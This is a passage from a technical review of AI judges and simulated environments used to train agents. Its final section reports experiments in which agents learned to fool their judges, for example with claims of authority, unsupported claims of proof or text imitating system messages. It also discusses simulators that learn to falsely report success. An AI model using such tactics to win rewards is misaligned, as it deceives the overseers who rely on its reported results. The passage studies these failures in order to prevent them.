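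The family effect remained after controlling for human verdicts on quality, although two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the sample. Familiarity may partly explain the effect. A judge assigned text from its own family about twice the probability per token that it assigned to text from other families, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Earlier results varied more across models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, but Llama and Mistral models did not favour their families.

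These measurements don't directly show how much the bias harms training, because they compare the agent's model family with other families, while GRPO compares an agent's attempts with one another. If a judge adds the same bonus to every attempt, subtracting the group's average removes it. But if the judge returns only 0 or 1, being equally lenient towards every attempt can still turn a borderline failure into a success. The bonus could also vary between attempts if the judge gives higher scores to text it can predict more easily. GRPO would then train the agent to write more like the judge, whether or not the work improves.

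### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour an agent trained on text from a model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage in their paper of the same name. In their setup, one model generates training data, a student model learns from it, and a judge model scores the student. If the generator and the judge are related, the student may score higher because it has picked up features that the judge favours, such as tone or layout.

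They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three generators then judged the students against each other. The preference leakage score for two students i and j is

½ [ (W(i,i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j,j) − A(j)) / A(j) ]

where W(i,i) is the win rate that student i gets from its own generator, and A(i) is the average of the win rates that the two judges give student i. In an evenly matched pair, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins and the other student about 38%.

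Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the relationship between generator and judge, using Mistral-7B students with GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting pair. Their scores on two sets of test questions, in per cent, were:

| Relationship of generator to judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Generator learned from the judge's text, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
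| Generator learned from the judge's text, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Same family and series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Inheritance, in which one model learns from another's text, had almost as large an effect as using the same model twice. Belonging to the same family had a much smaller effect, although the judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also older and weaker. A developer who checks only the models' names could therefore miss the stronger connection, because a student from one family may have learned most of its style from a model in another.

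The effect also depended on which judges were paired. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none, with average scores of −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. All the large scores came from pairs that included Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 give high scores to similar answers, so each judge rates the other's student much as it rates its own.

Much of the preference seems to come from style. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming.

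The score also depended on how the student learned. It averaged 23.6% for students that copied the generators' answers and 5.2% for students that learned from the generators' preferences between pairs of existing answers. The second method is closer to learning from a judge's rewards, but it used a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps collecting new verdicts on the agent's latest attempts.

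Simia-RL combined both kinds of learning and used o4-mini in each. The judge's instructions were about task completion and rule-following, which should make its judgments depend less on style than a general question about quality would.

### How often models make the same mistake

A judge can also overlook an agent's mistakes because it would have made them too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. They used results from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm.

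| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong choices | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement found | 42.3% | 60% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they share a base architecture | 7.6 points | not available |
| Increase if both are more accurate by one standard deviation | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

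The last three rows come from a regression that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed. Accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer on Helm but less on HuggingFace. In both datasets, most of the overlap was present even between models from different developers, so choosing another family removes only part of the problem.

Some of this overlap may have little to do with the models. Certain wrong options are tempting to anyone, so random choice is a low baseline. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the measured overlap, particularly for accurate models, which would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

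Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a more detailed measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the average probability, across questions, that the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, this is the sum, over all options, of the product of the two models' probabilities. c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as good as these two at finding the right option but spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong ones. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than c_exp, and 1 is the maximum. If two models each give the right option 60% on average and every question has four options, c_exp is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 0.41. An observed agreement of 0.60 would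 then give a CAPA of about 0.32.

To test whether overlap grows with capability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Overlap rose with accuracy. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the values may differ for current ones, but the trend is evidence against expecting a better judge from another company to make independent mistakes.

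In another test, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 51%.

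These percentages give a rough minimum for the false acceptance rate. If 41% of the smaller Qwen model's free-text answers were also right, the judge must have accepted at least 30 of the 59 wrong answers in every 100, or about half. The same calculation for Llama gives about a third. Free-text answers are usually harder to get right than multiple-choice ones, so the true rates may be higher. The difference between the two models can't be attributed to family alone, because they also differ in size, and a larger model's errors may be easier or harder to spot.

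Kim and colleagues examined a simpler case, in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially related ones, and understated that of stronger models. The usual training setup resembles the first case, with a stronger model judging a weaker one. But a prompted judge may check the reasoning and reject an answer it would have given itself, so the effect may not be the same size in training.

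### Verification within and across families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of related and unrelated judges. The study tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. One model solved each problem, and a judge without access to a reference answer decided whether the solution was correct. The judge was the solver itself, a different model from the same family, or a model from another family.

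The main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It estimates how much a solver's accuracy would rise if it generated answers until the judge accepted one. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families.

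Judges that were more accurate at solving problems tended to have higher false acceptance rates for their own solutions and those of related models, but slightly lower rates for other families. Post-training for reasoning similarly made Qwen judges more likely to accept their own wrong solutions but more useful for checking other families. This is a drawback when a strong model trains against a copy of itself.

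Model family was partly a proxy for how similar two models' solutions were. Lu and colleagues compared the models' solutions using numerical representations of their meaning. The closer the judge's solutions were to the solver's, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, both within and across families. A judge from another company can therefore be a poor choice if it solves problems the same way as the agent.

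Another possible explanation for the low gains from self-checking is that the models had already checked their work. Qwen3 models used phrases that suggest checking in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, so there may have been few errors left for the same model to find. This doesn't explain why false acceptance rose with similarity across families.

Verifier gain also makes an unrelated judge look better than it would be in training. A solver that keeps trying loses little when the judge rejects a correct answer, because it can produce another one. In GRPO, that correct answer gets no reward and may get a negative advantage. In the earlier worked example on shared errors, the unrelated judge rejected a fifth of the correct answers but would still have a verifier gain of 32 points, compared with 33 for the judge with independent errors and 18 for the judge with shared errors.

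Judges helped most in mathematics and logic, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one. The gains were smaller on questions that depend on factual recall, where the judge needs the same knowledge as the solver. Judging a flight change involves both kinds of checking, because confirming that the total is under $100 takes only arithmetic, but recognising an invented airline rule takes knowledge of the real rules or access to them. The experiments used single solutions, so it is unclear whether judges from another model family keep their advantage on long trajectories with tool calls.

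### Panels of judges

If judges make independent mistakes, a majority vote can remove most of them. Three such judges that each accept 10% of wrong answers would produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%. Panels of models from several families should fall between these figures, since models from different developers share many but not all errors.

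A mixed panel of judges can do little to prevent empty answers from being accepted. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 87.6% of them and Llama3-70B accepted 83.4%. Both must therefore have accepted at least 71% of the empty answers, and on those any third judge would have been outvoted. A panel of three needs at least two judges that reject the error, and choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee this.

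Panels dilute a preference that only one member has. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the average lift from a judge of the same family was 6.7 percentage points, which would shrink to about 1.7 points in an equally weighted panel of four families. Changing the panel's composition still altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel in which every family had equal weight, though this doesn't establish which panel was right. On the responses where both human annotators agreed, the panel matched them only 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always choosing the most common verdict.

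The order of the responses caused more error than model family did. Swapping the two responses reversed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons across the four judges, and in 78.8% for Gemma. A judge that scores one attempt at a time avoids this problem, but a panel that compares attempts in pairs has to run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

For training, the voting rule can be stricter than a majority, because wrongly accepted attempts tend to do more harm than wrongly rejected ones. If all three judges must accept an attempt and their errors are independent, the false acceptance rate falls from 10% for one judge to 0.1%. But if each judge accepts 95% of correct attempts, all three together accept only about 86%. This loss can matter more on hard tasks, where the agent may produce few correct attempts.

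## Training experiments that change which models are paired

A judge that overlooks a related model's mistakes in a fixed set of answers can still produce an agent that is no worse, because the outcome also depends on what the agent writes during training. The direct way to test the effect of the pairing is to train the same agent several times and change only the environment model. Researchers have varied the environment model's size, its training history and whether it shares parameters with the agent, but they have usually changed more than one thing at once.

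### A larger environment model for the same agents

TRUSTEE normally uses Qwen3-8B for every part of the environment. Tang and colleagues also trained their three agents with Qwen3.5-397B in its place. The BFCL scores, in per cent, were:

| Agent | Environment model | Non-Live | Live | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None (untrained) | 8.38 | 4.74 | 0.00 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 83.92 | 72.54 | 7.88 |
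| | Qwen3.5-397B | 78.42 | 73.58 | 2.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | None (untrained) | 87.77 | 82.16 | 32.12 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 88.96 | 81.35 | 35.62 |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 87.23 | 80.01 | 37.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (untrained) | 87.77 | 80.31 | 39.88 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 89.65 | 82.16 | 46.38 |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 88.35 | 79.20 | 41.25 |

The larger environment model led to a lower score in seven of the nine comparisons. On multi-turn tasks, the Qwen3-8B agent scored 41.25 with the larger environment model and 46.38 with the smaller one, a difference of about 41 tasks out of 800. Training with the larger model improved that agent's multi-turn score by only 1.37 points and lowered its Live score.

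This result fits better with Tang and colleagues' view that much of the learning in TRUSTEE comes from the hidden information and the design of the tasks than with the idea that agents learn mainly by acquiring the environment model's abilities. If they did, training with a much stronger model should have improved them more.

Tang and colleagues tentatively attribute this result to two properties of the larger model. They ran a compressed version that stores its parameters as eight-bit numbers, which can reduce accuracy, and the model is sparse, using only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. Neither explanation is convincing, because Qwen3.5-397B still uses twice as many parameters per token as Qwen3-8B and had the highest overall state accuracy of the seven general models in EnvSimBench.

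The training settings may have favoured the smaller model. With Qwen3-8B as both agent and environment, Tang and colleagues raised and lowered the default number of tools, number of turns and speed at which tasks get harder. Every change reduced every score, in one case cutting the multi-turn score to 35.88. The defaults therefore suited Qwen3-8B well, but they may not suit a model that can keep track of longer conversations.

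The swap also changed the tasks, because the environment model writes them. Its rewards control how quickly the tasks become harder, so a stricter judge would have kept the agent on easier tasks for longer. Because the same model serves as the task writer, the simulators and the judge, the experiment can't show which role caused the lower scores.

Relatedness between the agent and environment models may affect performance. On multi-turn tasks, the two agents built on the same base as Qwen3-8B did better with Qwen3-8B as their environment, while Qwen3-4B did better with the larger model. But Qwen3-4B did better with Qwen3-8B on both single-turn parts, so the pattern is inconsistent. Chance is also hard to rule out, because even if the two environment models were equally good, the larger one would lose at least seven of nine independent comparisons about 9% of the time. These nine comparisons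 are not independent, since they come from only three pairs of training runs.

The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a bigger environment model isn't reliably better, and weak evidence that it is worse. Both environment models are Qwen models, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of model family.

### Different simulators for supervised fine-tuning

Li, Inan and colleagues compared two simulators at the stage before reinforcement learning. They had o4-mini and GPT-5 each write 15,000 trajectories and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set. The table gives the scores of the resulting agents, in per cent. (Mind2Web tests web browsing.)

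| Test | Trajectories by o4-mini | Trajectories by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeBench, two applications | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 24.7 | 23.6 |
| WebShop | 69.2 | 65.9 |
| Mind2Web | 23 | 28 |
| τ²-bench Airline | 20 | 30 |
| τ²-bench Retail | 28.7 | 40.2 |

Li, Inan and colleagues describe the two simulators, GPT-5 and o4-mini, as similar on most tasks. That is fair for office work, but in customer service the choice of simulator made a difference of 10 to 11.5 points, several times what reinforcement learning later added. GPT-5's skill as an agent doesn't explain this difference well, because it beats o4-mini by 8 points on retail tasks but by only 1 point on airline tasks. On OfficeBench, o4-mini may have had an advantage because it also produced the 76 trajectories that both simulators expanded.

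Both simulators come from OpenAI, so this comparison doesn't vary the environment model's family either. Li, Inan and colleagues did vary the agent's family, by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on their synthetic trajectories. On the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the average score rose from 14.7 to 40.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.7 to 36.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9.5 to 31.7 for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 18.1 to 34.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. A family mismatch therefore doesn't prevent an agent from learning, but we can't tell whether it reduces the gain, because there was no OpenAI agent to compare with.

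*EnvACE* reports further tests of an 8-billion-parameter Simia model that help resolve the earlier disagreement over its scores. The model got 1.47% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks right, close to the 2.00% that Tang and colleagues measured. On τ²-bench it scored 51.0 on airline tasks and 49.3 on retail, close to Li, Inan and colleagues' own results. The customer-service gains therefore look real, and something in Tang and colleagues' setup probably lowered their customer-service scores. Two teams have now found the collapse on function calling, but if the model's output is in a format that BFCL's software can't read, that would have lowered both teams' scores.

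### Reward models from the agent's own lineage

A reward model's training history can matter more than its measured accuracy, even within one model family. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same agent, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. The agent is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model. Some of the reward models were built from Tulu models and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version of the same base. They also differed in training data, training settings and accuracy.

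Malik and colleagues trained with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.05. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint over several settings, so overlong training alone can't explain a low score.

Before training, the agent averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that matched it in lineage and training prompts mostly raised its average to about 60, roughly the score of a Tulu model trained directly on the preference pairs without a reward model. With reward models based on Llama Instruct, the agent often didn't improve, and lowering the KL coefficient to 0.0325 did not remove the gap. The agent also did worse when the reward model had learned from different prompts than PPO used, but the model that the reward model was based on had the strongest effect.

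Benchmark rank was a poor guide to these outcomes. On most RewardBench 2 questions, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Very low scores did predict poor training, but among matched reward models, scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar agents. A developer choosing by rank would have picked the lineage that failed, because the best reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored between 69.4 and 72.8, depending on their training data, while those based on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored between 63.5 and 68.2.

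Malik and colleagues found the same problem when they tested other benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with worse training results.

The cause of this effect is less clear, but the evidence suggests that the Llama-based reward models did not misjudge Tulu's answers. In a separate experiment, Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers per question with the same Tulu agent and used each of 113 reward models to choose one. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87. The mismatched reward models also did well, so they could evidently rank the agent's answers before training.

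Training must therefore introduce the problem. As the agent's answers change, a reward model from another lineage may score them less accurately than a matched one would. Its scores may also vary too little for this agent, which Razin and colleagues' theory allows. A third possible cause is specific to PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. Developers often initialize this network as a copy of the reward model. If Malik and colleagues did so, a mismatched reward model would also have given the agent a mismatched estimator, and the problem might disappear under GRPO, which has no such network.

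The finding also covers only a mismatch within one model family, since Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model processes, because combining two tokenizers in PPO is complicated. This excluded reward models based on Qwen. A prompted judge would be easier to test across families because it takes ordinary text as input.

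Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a reward model from their own agent's lineage, using the recipe of a top reward model, rather than use the top model itself. For a prompted judge, the nearest equivalent would be to use the agent's own starting model as the judge, as TRUSTEE does with Qwen3-8B. That would be a large extrapolation from this evidence, because a prompted judge is not separately trained on preference pairs and may fail for different reasons.

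### Crossing ten agents with ten reward models

The most complete experiment pairing different agents with different reward models uses only one base model. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built ten agents and ten reward models from LLaMA2-7B, using different amounts of training data to vary their quality. They then trained each agent with each reward model on questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 10.

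Better agents and better reward models generally gave better results up to a point, after which improving either model made no further difference. Malik and colleagues found a similar plateau among matched reward models.

To look for a cause, Lu, Shen and colleagues asked people to choose between answers from two of the agents to each of 1,000 instructions. Their best reward model disagreed with people about 40% of the time (35% in the paper's abstract), though it did well on standard preference data. Guessing would produce 50% disagreement. Larger base models didn't help, with agreement at 60.5% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, 60.7% for 13 billion and 60.4% for 70 billion. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because people also disagree with one another about answers of similar quality.

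Lu, Shen and colleagues argue that a reward model's errors matter in proportion to how likely the agent is to trigger them. For an instruction I, they define a score called SEAM:

SEAM(I) = Σ P(r | I) · ε(r)

The sum runs over a sample of answers r that the reward model may misjudge. P(r | I) is the probability that the agent writes r in response to instruction I, and ε(r) is the size of the misjudgement. In one version, GPT-4 writes 30 deliberately worse answers to each instruction, and ε(r) is the amount by which the reward model scores a worse answer above the good one, or zero if it scores the worse answer no higher. Because P(r | I) depends on the agent, the same reward model would receive different scores with different agents.

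Removing the 20% of instructions with the lowest SEAM scores improved training by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. However, the scores were computed with the logarithm of the probability, adjusted for length, instead of the probability itself. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, and more so for unlikely text, so an unlikely error lowers the score more than a likely one of the same size, which is the reverse of what SEAM's definition implies. The improvement therefore supports removing instructions that the reward model handles badly, but does little to confirm that likely errors matter most.

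A comparison of methods supports the idea somewhat more strongly. A third version of SEAM used automated attacks to find answers that fool the reward model. The attacks succeeded, but they produced garbled text that the agent would almost never have written, and this version was the least useful for choosing training data.

Another limitation is that SEAM uses the agent's probabilities from before training, so it would give no warning of a rare error that training later makes common.

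### One model as both agent and environment

*EnvACE*, which trains one model both to act and to write the tools' replies, removes the mismatch between agent and simulator altogether. Everything the model writes in an attempt gets the same reward, but the method computes advantages separately for the two roles:

A = R − μ(role)

where R is the reward of the attempt and μ(role) is the average reward over everything the model wrote in that role, across four attempts at the task. A separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is the judge.

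The main comparison used Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench, averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks. The untrained model scored 30.0 and ordinary GRPO raised this to 31.2. With two separately trained models, one acting and one playing the environment, the score was 35.5, and with one model in both roles it was 36.7. Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO therefore did not require shared parameters. Only the remaining 1.2 points support the paper's claim that acting and simulating should share parameters. Since the score fluctuated between checkpoints during training, that difference is too small to be confident about.

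Giving both roles the same reward can train the simulator to report success when an action should fail, which can't happen with a fixed simulator. When the agent books a flight without payment details, as in the earlier example, a false confirmation is more likely to lead to a reward than a realistic error message. If the judge accepts the result, training reinforces both the careless booking and the false confirmation. The simulator could eventually report that every action worked, and the agent would learn to act as if that were true.

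The benchmark results don't show how much of this happened. The 8-billion-parameter agent's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 42.09 to 45.29, so its simulated tools must have remained realistic enough to be useful. But the 4-billion-parameter agent's score on the same tasks fell from 37.25 to 29.63, and the larger agent's score on telecom tasks fell from 20.8 to 17.3. Either overly convenient replies or ordinary training problems would cause losses like these. Comparing the model's simulated replies with those of real tools, both before and after training, would test this directly.

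Some evidence suggests that training made the model a more useful simulator. In another experiment, the agent could rehearse each task twice in simulation before attempting it. Its τ²-bench average was 31.4 without rehearsal, 32.2 when the untrained model simulated the rehearsals and 38.0 when the trained model did. These figures come from single runs, and the trained model may be a more accurate simulator or may merely suit this agent better.

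### Traits that pass between models with a shared base

Pairing related models could also transfer traits that have nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any data that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the remaining numbers, which increased the student's preference for owls. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models.

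Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose both models start from the same parameters and the teacher's have since moved by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs change when its parameters change, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η towards matching them, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

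Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it. If the two models start from different parameters, J differs between them and nothing guarantees this.

The result applies most directly to supervised fine-tuning on another model's trajectories. Simia-RL's agents were fine-tuned this way on trajectories from o4-mini and GPT-5, but they have a different base model, so this kind of transfer is unlikely. They could still pick up visible stylistic habits, as in the experiments on preference leakage. TRUSTEE's Qwen3-8B agent shares a base model with its environment model, but its training update excludes the environment model's tokens, so the agent is not trained to imitate them.

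A reward carries much less information than text. The 25,600 rewards in a full TRUSTEE run, each with three possible values, can carry at most about 5 kilobytes, which would still be enough to convey a simple preference. Whether they could do so depends on how the judge scores. If the judge's parameters were the agent's base parameters plus a small change Δ, and it gave higher rewards to text to which it assigned higher probability, the first update would include a term FΔ. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the agent's output probabilities are to its parameters. The overlap between FΔ and Δ is again never negative, so the agent would pick up some of the judge's traits.

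Real judges follow criteria and return coarse verdicts, which should weaken this effect. But Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text they can predict easily, so the assumption is plausible. Cloud and colleagues' student models learned by imitation, so that result alone isn't evidence that traits transfer through rewards. A suitable test would give the same harmless trait to two judges, one that shares the agent's base model and one that doesn't. Each judge would then train a separate copy of the agent by rewarding unrelated work such as arithmetic. If only the agent trained by the judge with the same base acquired the trait, the shared base would be the likely reason.

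### An experiment that would isolate model family

None of these training experiments compared environment models of equal ability from different families. Razin and colleagues came closest. They compared reward models from several families and found no consistent advantage to using one from the same family as the model being trained.

A cleaner experiment would take an agent and an environment model from each of three families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and train the agent in each of the nine pairings. The tasks should have a real, executable version, so that a gold check could score every agent without influencing the reward. Every pairing should use the same task list, hidden information, training settings and number of steps. The experiment would also have to leave out TRUSTEE's rising difficulty, since it lets the judge change the tasks.

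The judge and the simulator need separate experiments. In one, the agents would use real tools and only the judge would vary. In the other, a program would compute the reward and only the simulator would vary.

The environment models' ability is hard to match because models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly as judges. The researchers could select versions that are equally accurate on a common set of answers, but those answers should come from a fourth family. If they came from the three agents, a judge that was too lenient towards its own family would look less accurate, and the researchers might replace it with a better one, cancelling out the effect under study.

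With all nine pairings, a simple calculation separates family from ability. Suppose the gold score of agent i trained with environment model j is

score(i, j) = m + a(i) + e(j) + f · same(i, j)

where m is the overall level, a(i) the agent's strength, e(j) the environment model's strength and same(i, j) equals 1 if they share a family and 0 otherwise. The family effect f is then the average of the three same-family pairings minus the average of the six others. Each agent and each environment model has equal weight in both averages, so their individual strengths cancel.

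Each pairing needs repeated runs because the effect may be only a few points. If runs of the same pairing have a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per pairing give f a standard error of about 0.8. An effect of 2 or 3 points would then probably be detectable, but an effect of 1 point would not. Three runs per pairing add up to 27 training runs for each of the two experiments. TRUSTEE took 26 hours to train Qwen3-8B on a machine with eight graphics processors, so at that speed each experiment would take one such machine about a month.

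With only three families, f would partly reflect the particular models that represent them. A fourth environment model that shares an agent's base model but not its post-training, as Llama Instruct does with Tulu, would help separate the effect of lineage from that of family. The researchers should also record false acceptances and false rejections on each agent's answers throughout training. If same-family judges accepted more wrong answers but the agents trained with them did just as well on the gold check, shared blind spots would exist but do little harm over a run of that length.

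## Training runs in which the agent learns to fool its judge

Tests on fixed answers don't reveal which of a judge's flaws an agent will exploit, because that also depends on what the agent writes. Lyu and colleagues trained an agent against seven judges to find out whether this is predictable before training.

### Exposure and the 36 runs

The prediction needs two measurements: the agent's propensity to produce a given kind of wrong answer and the judge's false acceptance rate for it. Their product is the exposure. Lyu and colleagues used 32 problems per training step with eight attempts at each, so they scaled it to

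exposure = 256 × propensity × false acceptance rate

This is the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind in one step at the start of training. The flaw that leads to rewards fastest should take hold first.

The agent was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, working on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judges compared each answer with the correct one, and their verdict was the only reward. The researchers looked for flaws in the judges using 14 kinds of answer that contained no mathematics, such as isolated symbols, bare claims to be correct and text that imitates a system message. They measured how often each judge accepted an example of each kind across 471 problems. A rule-based gold check decided which answers were really correct.

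Only 19 of the untrained agent's 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 kinds of flaw, so Lyu and colleagues seeded the flaws by fine-tuning the agent on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the agent, rotating the frequencies so that every kind appeared once at each. Testing each kind at three frequencies with the same judge separates the effect of how often the agent produces a flaw from the effect of how readily the judge accepts it.

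The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four of them combined four judges, the three versions of the agent, and two problem sets, one easy and one hard. Nine tested three more judges on the hard problems, and three used an agent without seeded flaws. A flaw counted as exploited when the share of test outputs that were wrong, showed that flaw and were accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

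Agents exploited a flaw in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measurement, taken before training, predicted the flaw that agents exploited first. The last column covers six additional runs in which the researchers planted only two flaws.

| Highest value before training | Correct in the 12 main runs | Correct in the 6 two-flaw runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| False acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 |
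| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 |

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false acceptance rate in predicting whether agents exploit a flaw at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited flaw had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false acceptance rate 93.7% of the time. A judge's false acceptance rates alone are therefore a useful warning. The 12 main runs started from only three versions of the agent, so they are not fully independent.

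A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether agents would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and had higher balanced accuracy (0.979 compared with 0.933), yet agents exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the seeded flaws on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

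No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. No flaw took hold in the three runs without seeding, where the agent's exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted every flawed answer. These results are reassuring only for agents whose fine-tuning data is clean. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which cheating returned during reinforcement learning when cheating examples made up just 1% of the fine-tuning data. Systems such as Simia-RL fine-tune on tens of thousands of conversations written by other models, and cheating in 1% of them could go unnoticed.

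### A common flaw against a more readily accepted one

In one of the two-flaw runs, the agent made claims of authority in 2.13% of its answers and unsupported claims of proof in 0.59%. The judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accepted the claims of authority 61% of the time and the claims of proof 90% of the time. The exposures were:

- claims of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3
- claims of proof: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

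A flaw's exposure is how often it occurs multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A flaw accepted 61% of the time therefore has higher exposure than one accepted 90% of the time if it is more than about 1.5 times as common (0.90/0.61). Claims of authority, the flaw accepted 61% of the time, were 3.6 times as common as the other, and the agent exploited them first.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, the starting step was nearly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted curve predicted that exploitation would begin at step 82 in this run, with a range from 44 to 153, and it began at step 60. In all six two-flaw runs, exploitation began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, because the agents collected rewards faster than in the main runs as the flawed answers spread.

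The first flaw the agent learns to exploit can later be replaced by another. In a repeat of this run with a different random seed, claims of authority took hold at step 50, but claims of proof followed at step 70 and had replaced them by step 300. Once most attempts in a group make claims of authority, the group's average reward is about 0.61. A claim of proof, with an average reward of 0.90, then has a positive expected advantage and becomes more common. This can happen only if the agent still produces some claims of proof, which it had stopped doing in the original run. For a long training run, the flaw with the highest false acceptance rate may therefore predict the final outcome better than the flaw with the highest exposure.

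### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 runs in which the agent learned to fool its judge used problems that the original agent had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, the agent did not learn to exploit any flaw, even at exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted 14.7% of the flawed answers in both sets, so they were no stricter on the easy problems.

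The difference lies in what GRPO compares a flawed answer with. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all answers to hard problems and 64% of those to easy ones. If a judge accepts a flaw with probability f and the average answer with probability q, the flaw's expected advantage is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a flaw accepted 61% of the time, this is about 0.98 on the hard problems and −0.06 on the easy ones, so the flaw is much better than the agent's usual attempt at a hard problem and slightly worse than its usual attempt at an easy one. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity, the product separated exploited from unexploited flaws better than exposure did (99.3% versus 97.4%).

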